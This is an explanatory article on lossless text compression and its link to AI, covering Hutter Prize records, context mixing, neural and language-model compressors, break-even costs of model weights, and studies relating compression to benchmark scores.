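The record list in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives these totals for enwik9:

| Date | Contestant | Program | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
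| July 2019 (baseline) | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 116,673,681 |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast-cmix | 114,156,155 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 |

The record fell by 5% in five years, from 0.93 to 0.89 bits per byte. All five programs use context mixing. They predict the file one bit at a time with many small models, each based on a different context, such as the last few characters or the current word. A mixer combines their probabilities, and an arithmetic coder encodes the actual bit.

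In the usual form of mixing, the program converts each model's probability p into ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies it by that model's weight, adds the results and converts the sum back into a probability. If two models with weight 1 give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 that the next bit is 1, their odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 multiply to 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93. If the bit is 1, encoding it takes 0.10 bits, compared with 0.15 using the first model alone. If it is 0, encoding it takes 3.9 bits. After each bit, the program adjusts the weights in favour of the models that were right, so it can rely on different models in prose and in tables.

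A Lempel–Ziv coder must stop copying when the text departs from the earlier passage, and it uses bits to specify one earlier position even when many positions have the same continuation. Context mixing combines the statistics from all those positions, and its contexts need not be strings of adjacent characters. *fx-cmix* lists contexts for the enclosing bracket or quotation mark, the column of a table, and the type of link or template. A program with such contexts can predict a closing bracket after a phrase that has not appeared before.

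For *fx2-cmix*, Orav and Knoll added language processing and reordered the articles, among other changes. According to Fraser, the language processing involves word stems, parts of speech and a list of very common words. Reordering puts similar articles close together, so that the models process each article soon after learning from similar ones.

The time limit has affected who wins. In 2021, Margaritov's program took 67 hours on a machine where the limit was 60 (Hutter and Mahoney, 2021, *Re: HKCP Time*). Hutter accepted it but told Knoll that his rival entry, cmix-hp, was too slow. Mahoney's benchmark lists cmix-hp at 113.7 megabytes, more than a megabyte below Margaritov's total, but cmix-hp is not on the prize's record list.

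### Neural networks without the prize's limits

Mahoney's benchmark uses the same file but has no prize money and allows slower programs and GPUs. The score includes the size of the decompressor but not the compressor. The table shows results from his March 2026 list, with times measured on different machines.

| Program | Method | Total size | Bits per byte | Time to compress | Time to decompress |
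|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compress | LZW | 424.6 MB | 3.40 | 103 seconds | 70 seconds |
| gzip | LZ77 and Huffman coding | 322.6 MB | 2.58 | 101 seconds | 17 seconds |
| xz | LZ77 with a large window | 197.4 MB | 1.58 | 98 minutes | 20 seconds |
| cmix | Context mixing | 108.2 MB | 0.87 | 7.2 days | 7.4 days |
| nncp | Transformer | 107.3 MB | 0.86 | 2.8 days | 2.8 days |

Nncp, by the French programmer Fabrice Bellard, was in first place. It predicts with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The network starts untrained and learns from each stretch of text after encoding it. The decompressor starts with an identical network and repeats the training on the text it has recovered, so the file does not have to contain the trained weights. Decompression therefore takes as long as compression, whereas an LZ77 decoder only has to copy.

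*Tufazip* (He, 2026) extended this approach and reached 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte. It starts with a Transformer of 34 million parameters, trained in advance and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per parameter. Tufazip copies the Transformer's two layers to make a network with twelve layers and 163 million parameters, and the copies then change independently as the network learns from the file. The starting weights count towards the total, so they have to save more than 4.33 megabytes to be worth including.

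In *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, Downing (2026) reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week to compress or decompress the file. The GPUs alone disqualify it from the Hutter Prize.

Tufazip beats nncp by 1.9 megabytes, but it was second on the benchmark when He submitted it on 7 September 2026, so another program had taken the lead since March. According to Downing, a dozen compressors could beat its score by 21 November, all of them hybrids that do not rely on a neural network alone. Mixing different kinds of predictors therefore still gives the smallest files, even without the prize's hardware limits.

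Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, reported in August that entries were arriving at 30 times the previous rate and that the prize committee was testing software to help check them. One of the year's submissions, *cmix-obias*, modifies Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex, which builds on fx2-cmix. Its developers made the program 76% faster and used the time saved to run a larger neural network among its predictors. Bowery did not announce a new winner, and fx2-cmix is the latest entry known to have received an award. To beat it, a contestant needs a total below 109,685,197 bytes.

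### Objections

The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that one gigabyte of text is too little to reward large models. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte needs 800 terabytes of text to make up for the extra size. On enwik9, any pretrained model larger than 110 megabytes would lose to the current record even if it predicted every character perfectly.

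Hutter replies that a large network can learn during compression, so only its short code counts. Nncp and tufazip support this point. At two bytes per parameter, tufazip's full network would take 326 megabytes, about as much as the gzip file. But the prize's time and hardware limits still exclude such programs, and a network that learns from one gigabyte cannot acquire what modern language models learn from many terabytes. Hutter suggests larger collections of text as one solution.

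The essay instead proposes testing models on changes made to Wikipedia after they are submitted. Contestants could not have memorised this text, so the contest would no longer need to count the model's size. They would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. This would suit modern AI better but measure something different, since a model could succeed through knowledge from any amount of earlier training. The essay also finds that the prize had almost no influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, points out that the prize's winners were predicting the next token long before this became popular. This shows that the idea was sound, but not that language models got it from the prize.

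Fraser worries that the winners may have learned the file's formatting more than its content. He notes that they often exploit XML structure and Wikipedia's conventions, and he suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9. The rules allow programs that fail on every other file. Hutter responds that hand-written rules take up space, and that programs which learn rules from the data will do better and also work on other texts. He adds that people created the markup too, so it is part of human knowledge.

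Counting the program's size prevents contestants from hiding the text in it, but does not ensure that an improvement carries over to other texts. A winning entry has to save only about 1.1 megabytes, all of which could come from better handling of links and tables. Running the winning methods on other English text, with and without markup, would show how much of each gain comes from compressing the language itself better.

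Another complaint is that exact recovery forces programs to use bits to encode typing errors and other noise, which an intelligent reader would ignore. Hutter answers that errors are rare in enwik9 and add about the same amount to every contestant's compressed file. Some are informative, because a writer who confuses y and z may be using a keyboard from a particular country. A program can also store a corrected text with a list of the errors. These replies work well for text, where noise hardly affects the ranking, but are less convincing for photographs or sound recordings, where random variation can make up much of a losslessly compressed file.

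The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By that standard, a compact copy of an encyclopedia is not intelligent. The prize partly measures this efficiency, because when a program learns as it compresses, each poor prediction makes the file larger. Of two programs that end up predicting equally well, the one that learned faster produces the smaller file. But the programs learn from a single text, which contestants have had years to study, and that preparation counts toward the score only as bytes of code.

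The Hutter Prize does not test the ability to act. Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and he names compression and the pursuit of rewards as its key concepts. An agent's choices affect what it will observe next, so it must decide when to give up a reward in order to learn something. A compressor never has to make that decision, because its predictions have no effect on the next character of Wikipedia.

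## Language models against Lempel–Ziv compressors, 2023 to 2026

The Hutter Prize counts a model's weights towards the total size, which rules out large pretrained models. In *Language Modeling is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) dropped that restriction and measured how well such models compress text, images and sound. Most of the team, which included Hutter, worked at Google DeepMind.

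### The 2023 experiment

The largest model tested was Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had been trained on websites, books, computer code and Wikipedia, and its parameters stayed fixed during the test. An arithmetic coder used its predictions to compress the data. The conventional compressors were gzip, LZMA2 (the method in xz), the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC.

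Each program compressed a gigabyte each of enwik9, small greyscale patches from the ImageNet photograph collection, and speech from the LibriSpeech audiobook recordings. Chinchilla reads only text, so Delétang and colleagues had to convert every byte of image or sound into a character. They halved each byte's value, which gives a valid character code between 0 and 127, and stored the lost bit uncompressed. Those bits alone amount to 12.5% of the original data.

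The researchers cut the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each one separately, because moving the model's window along one byte at a time would have taken too long. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. For the conventional programs, the first figure is for the whole file and the second is for chunks.

| Compressor | Text (enwik9) | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
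| gzip | 32.3 / 48.1 | 70.7 / 68.6 | 36.4 / 38.5 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 / 50.0 | 57.9 / 62.4 | 29.9 / 38.2 |
| PNG | 42.9 / 80.6 | 58.5 / 61.7 | 32.2 / 37.6 |
| FLAC | 89.5 / 88.9 | 61.9 / 60.9 | 30.9 / 30.3 |
| Chinchilla 70B (chunks only) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

In the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compresses images to 43.4% of their original size, against PNG's 58.5%, and speech to 16.4%, against FLAC's 30.3%. Both Chinchilla figures are 4.6 points lower than in the results table, but Chinchilla ranks first with either set of figures.

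Lempel–Ziv programs compress text poorly in short chunks because each chunk starts with an empty window. The program has to store a word in full again even if it appeared a hundred times in earlier chunks. LZMA2, which normally gains from its large window, needs more than twice as much space as when it compresses the whole file, and falls behind gzip. Chinchilla starts every chunk with all it learned in training, so it is fairer to compare its 8.3% with LZMA2's whole-file 23.0%. Chinchilla still leads by a wide margin, but its training data included Wikipedia, so it had probably seen much of the test file.

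The image and speech results are more surprising, since Chinchilla had trained mainly on text. It must have picked up the patterns from the earlier part of each chunk. A small Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on enwik8, could not do this. It compressed enwik9 to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

However, PNG and FLAC were weak baselines in this comparison. LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, did slightly better than PNG on images and FLAC on speech when it compressed the whole file at once. PNG works better on complete pictures than on the long rows of small patches used here, and Delétang and colleagues had reduced the speech from 16 bits per sample to 8.

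### Counting the model

The percentages above are raw compression rates, which leave out the model's weights. Decompressing a file compressed with Chinchilla requires those weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The adjusted rate adds them to the size of the compressed file, and for Chinchilla on enwik9 it is 14,008.3%. Gzip's rate stays at 32.3% because its program is tiny.

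The weights are a fixed cost, so they matter less as the amount of data grows. For D gigabytes of similar text, gzip needs 0.323D, while Chinchilla needs 140 + 0.083D. The two are equal when

D = 140 / (0.323 − 0.083) ≈ 583 gigabytes.

The same calculation for the smaller Chinchilla models gives these break-even sizes on text:

| Model | Weights | Raw rate | Break-even with gzip | Break-even with LZMA2 |
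|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 11.3% | 9.5 GB | 17 GB |
| Chinchilla 7B | 14 GB | 10.2% | 63 GB | 109 GB |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 8.3% | 583 GB | 952 GB |

Using gzip's chunked rate would lower the 583 gigabytes to 352. The largest model must compress 6.6 terabytes of text before its extra savings over the 7B model offset the size of its extra weights. All these figures are optimistic, because they assume that Chinchilla would compress new text as well as it compresses Wikipedia.

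Small models can compress a single gigabyte better than gzip even when their weights count toward the compressed size. The 3.2-million-parameter Transformer has an adjusted rate of 17.7%, although it was trained on the first tenth of the test file. Tsai (2026) reached about 18% with a language model and no additional training. Both rates are lower than LZMA2's 23.0% but well above the Hutter Prize record of 11.1%, which includes the program.

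Whether a language model "beats gzip" therefore depends on how much data it compresses and whether the recipient already has the model. The size of the weights is almost negligible for an archive that compresses many terabytes with one copy, but it matters when someone sends a single file to a person who doesn't have the model. The raw rate measures how well a model predicts using everything it has learned, without counting the space needed to store that knowledge. The adjusted rate counts the model as well as the compressed data, which makes it closer to Kolmogorov complexity and so to the theory behind the Hutter Prize.

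### Gzip as a text generator

If prediction and compression are equivalent, gzip should also be able to write. To test this, Delétang and colleagues turned its code lengths into probabilities. Let C(x) be the compressed size of a text x in bits. For each possible next byte b, the program compresses x with b attached and gives b the weight

2^(C(x) − C(xb)).

The program divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get probabilities. It picks a byte at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

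"Language Modeling Is Compression" compares how gzip and Chinchilla 70B continue 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, which break off after "he or". Gzip produced strings such as "isbebmvcsouL". Chinchilla continued with "she may use either title" and went on in grammatical English about peerages.

Part of the trouble is that gzip saves space by copying strings of several bytes, while this procedure tests only one byte at a time. Gzip's output also comes in whole bytes. Suppose one next byte adds nothing to the compressed file and each of the other 255 adds eight bits. The favoured byte has a weight of 1, and the others have 1/256 each, or almost 1 together. The program therefore picks one of the others about half the time, and the text soon stops resembling anything in gzip's window.

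Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that a good compressor gives a good predictor if it is monotone, meaning that its codewords sort in the same order as the texts they represent. A fast monotone compressor whose average code length for a complete text is within δ bits of the entropy gives a fast predictor that is also within δ bits. In the other direction, arithmetic coding turns a fast predictor within δ bits into a fast monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits. Arithmetic coding is monotone because its intervals follow alphabetical order.

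The proof of the second part works by decoding random bits. A random bit string begins with a particular codeword of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so decoding random strings produces each text at least as often as its code length implies. We can then find the probability of a next word by counting the bit strings that decode to texts with that word in that place. With a monotone compressor, all the bit strings for texts with the same beginning are next to each other, so a binary search can find the first and the last, and subtraction gives how many there are. Without this order, the matching strings may be scattered among far too many others to count.

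This obstacle is real if one-way functions exist, as cryptographers widely believe. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Mazor and colleagues proved that, if they exist, some sources have a fast compressor with the best possible average length, while every fast predictor falls short by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the text. If no such functions existed, even in a weaker form, any good, fast compressor would yield a good predictor, apart from a small statistical error.

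They also showed why the one-step method loses accuracy. A source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4 has a probability ratio of 3 to 2, but code lengths in whole bits can express only ratios such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. The closest choice, 2 to 1, wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol, or about 14,000 bits over a million symbols. Their own construction adds its error only once for the whole text.

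Gzip's lack of monotonicity is probably not the main reason it generates such poor text. Even a perfect conversion would only guarantee a predictor that compresses Wikipedia as well as gzip does, and gzip's output is nearly four times the size of Chinchilla's. The theorem matters more for the first step of the argument behind the Hutter Prize, because a fast compressor does not always provide a fast way to calculate predictions, even though a short code always implies a high probability.

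### Compression and benchmark scores

The last step of that argument, from better compression to greater intelligence, needs evidence from real models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) carried out the main test in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They tested 31 openly available language models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, using average scores on 12 benchmarks as a stand-in for intelligence. The benchmarks covered general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics.

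Huang and colleagues collected roughly 100 to 130 million characters of matching text for each area, from web pages, code on GitHub and mathematics papers. They chose text from June to October 2023 to keep it out of the models' training data. Each model could look back over 1,900 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then calculated the bits per character from each model's probabilities.

Average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of the three areas. Scores typically lay about three percentage points from the line. The models came from different organisations and had different designs and training data, so the pattern is not limited to one model family.

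Larger models trained on more text tend both to predict better and to score higher on benchmarks, so the correlation would appear even if compression added nothing beyond scale. A stronger test would compare models of equal size and training compute. Some of the benchmarks also resemble compression tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Huang and colleagues took the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer.

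The correlation also depends on the choice of text. It was much weaker between mathematics scores and compression of web pages, and between general knowledge scores and compression of code. If compression measured one general ability, the match between text and test should matter less. The result fits the narrower claim that a model which predicts a kind of text well tends to do well on related tasks.

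Contamination can also weaken the link between compression and benchmark scores, by raising scores without a matching gain in compression. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They assigned suspiciously high probabilities to even the least predictable words in two benchmarks, which suggests that the questions were in their training data. Huang and colleagues excluded these models from the mathematics correlation.

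They also tested only base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training, called post-training, that turns them into assistants. Post-training can improve a model's answers while making it worse at predicting ordinary text, so bits per character could rise along with ability. The near-linear relation is therefore weak evidence about the assistants that most people use.

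In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found an exception: newer programming models showed no clear correlation between compression and scores in the original set-up. They then used a wider set of tasks, including repairing and explaining code, and measured compression on GitHub projects created after the models' training data ended. They also briefly trained each model on up to 4,995 examples so that it would answer in the right format. One small model returned 136 empty answers on a single benchmark before this training and only one afterwards, so its score could change greatly with little new knowledge.

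With these changes, the correlation reappeared at −0.956, but with the logarithm of the score. On the resulting curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. They chose the logarithm after comparing how well a straight line and a logarithmic curve fitted the data, so new models would better test the curve's shape.

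*Information Capacity* (2025) addresses scale more directly by measuring compression relative to the computation a model uses. Models of different sizes in the same series score nearly the same, which suggests that the measure removes much of the effect of size. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 scored highest on several of the five datasets, consistent with their strong results on other tasks. But the rankings changed between English text and computer code, so this measure does not give a single order of ability either.

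### New text, other languages and cost

*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) showed how well a small model can compress text. Its program combines a language model of only 135 million parameters with simple predictors that learn from the file as they process it. Wikipedia was almost certainly in the model's training data, so Tacconelli also tested the program on a British government report published a year after the model's release. The results are in bits per byte and exclude the size of the model's weights.

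| Compressor | enwik8 | Government report |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.916 | 2.189 |
| xz | 1.989 | 1.739 |
| cmix | 1.17 | 1.148 |
| Nacrith | 0.939 | 0.723 |

Nacrith's files were about a third the size of gzip's in both cases, so memorised text does not seem to explain most of its lead. But the report belongs to a series and may repeat passages from earlier editions that the model was trained on.

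Nacrith's weights take up about 500 megabytes, five times the size of enwik8. Nacrith would have to compress about 3.9 gigabytes of text like the government report before its savings over xz equaled the size of its weights.

Much of Nacrith's success comes from its coding. On the first megabyte of enwik8, the language model with a basic arithmetic coder used 1.82 bits per byte. That coder divided its range into 65,536 parts and had to reserve one for each of the model's 49,152 tokens, which left only a quarter of the range for the model's predictions. A finer division reduced the result to 1.30. Adding a second model, which counts short token sequences and takes over when its confidence is high, reduced it to 0.90. Because the same language model can produce files that differ in size by a factor of two, file size is an unreliable measure of how well the model predicts text.

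Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, obtained much weaker results with Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B on text in eight languages. The model compressed English text to an average of 25.0% of its original size, better than the 32.0% of zlib, which uses gzip's method, but worse than LZMA's 21.6%. On the other seven languages it averaged 35.1%, behind both zlib at 30.6% and LZMA at 19.0%. Of those seven, it beat zlib only on Chinese and Spanish.

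Their method understates what the model could do. To save time, they reduced its weights to four bits each and replaced arithmetic coding with a cruder scheme that records only the rank of each actual token among the model's guesses, then compresses those ranks with bzip2. The kind of text also varied by language, from legal documents to simple stories, so language alone does not explain the gaps between them.

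Haddadi and Teahan replaced each English letter in enwik8 with another, as in a simple cipher. LZMA still compressed the file to 24.8% of its original size, because every repetition was still there. The language model's result rose from 28.0% to 63.4%. A description of the cipher takes only a few hundred bits, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity hardly changed. A reader who solved the cipher could predict the text almost as well as before, but this model could not use its knowledge of English once the spelling had changed.

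Slow speed remains a serious drawback of language models. LLaMA took about 12 hours per 100 megabytes on an older GPU, while the conventional programs needed minutes. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) reached 181 kilobytes per second on an Nvidia A100 while compressing files to about one-seventh of their original size. At that rate a gigabyte takes about an hour and a half, whereas gzip took 101 seconds in Mahoney's benchmark.

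Decompression must also reproduce every probability exactly. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference can make the decoder choose the wrong token, which makes everything after it wrong too. UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) says this was the problem its developers had to solve before they could build a compressor. Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues' *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) lists it, along with the amount of computation required, as a main obstacle. Nacrith guarantees exact recovery only with the same type of GPU and the same software versions, while a gzip file opens on almost any computer.
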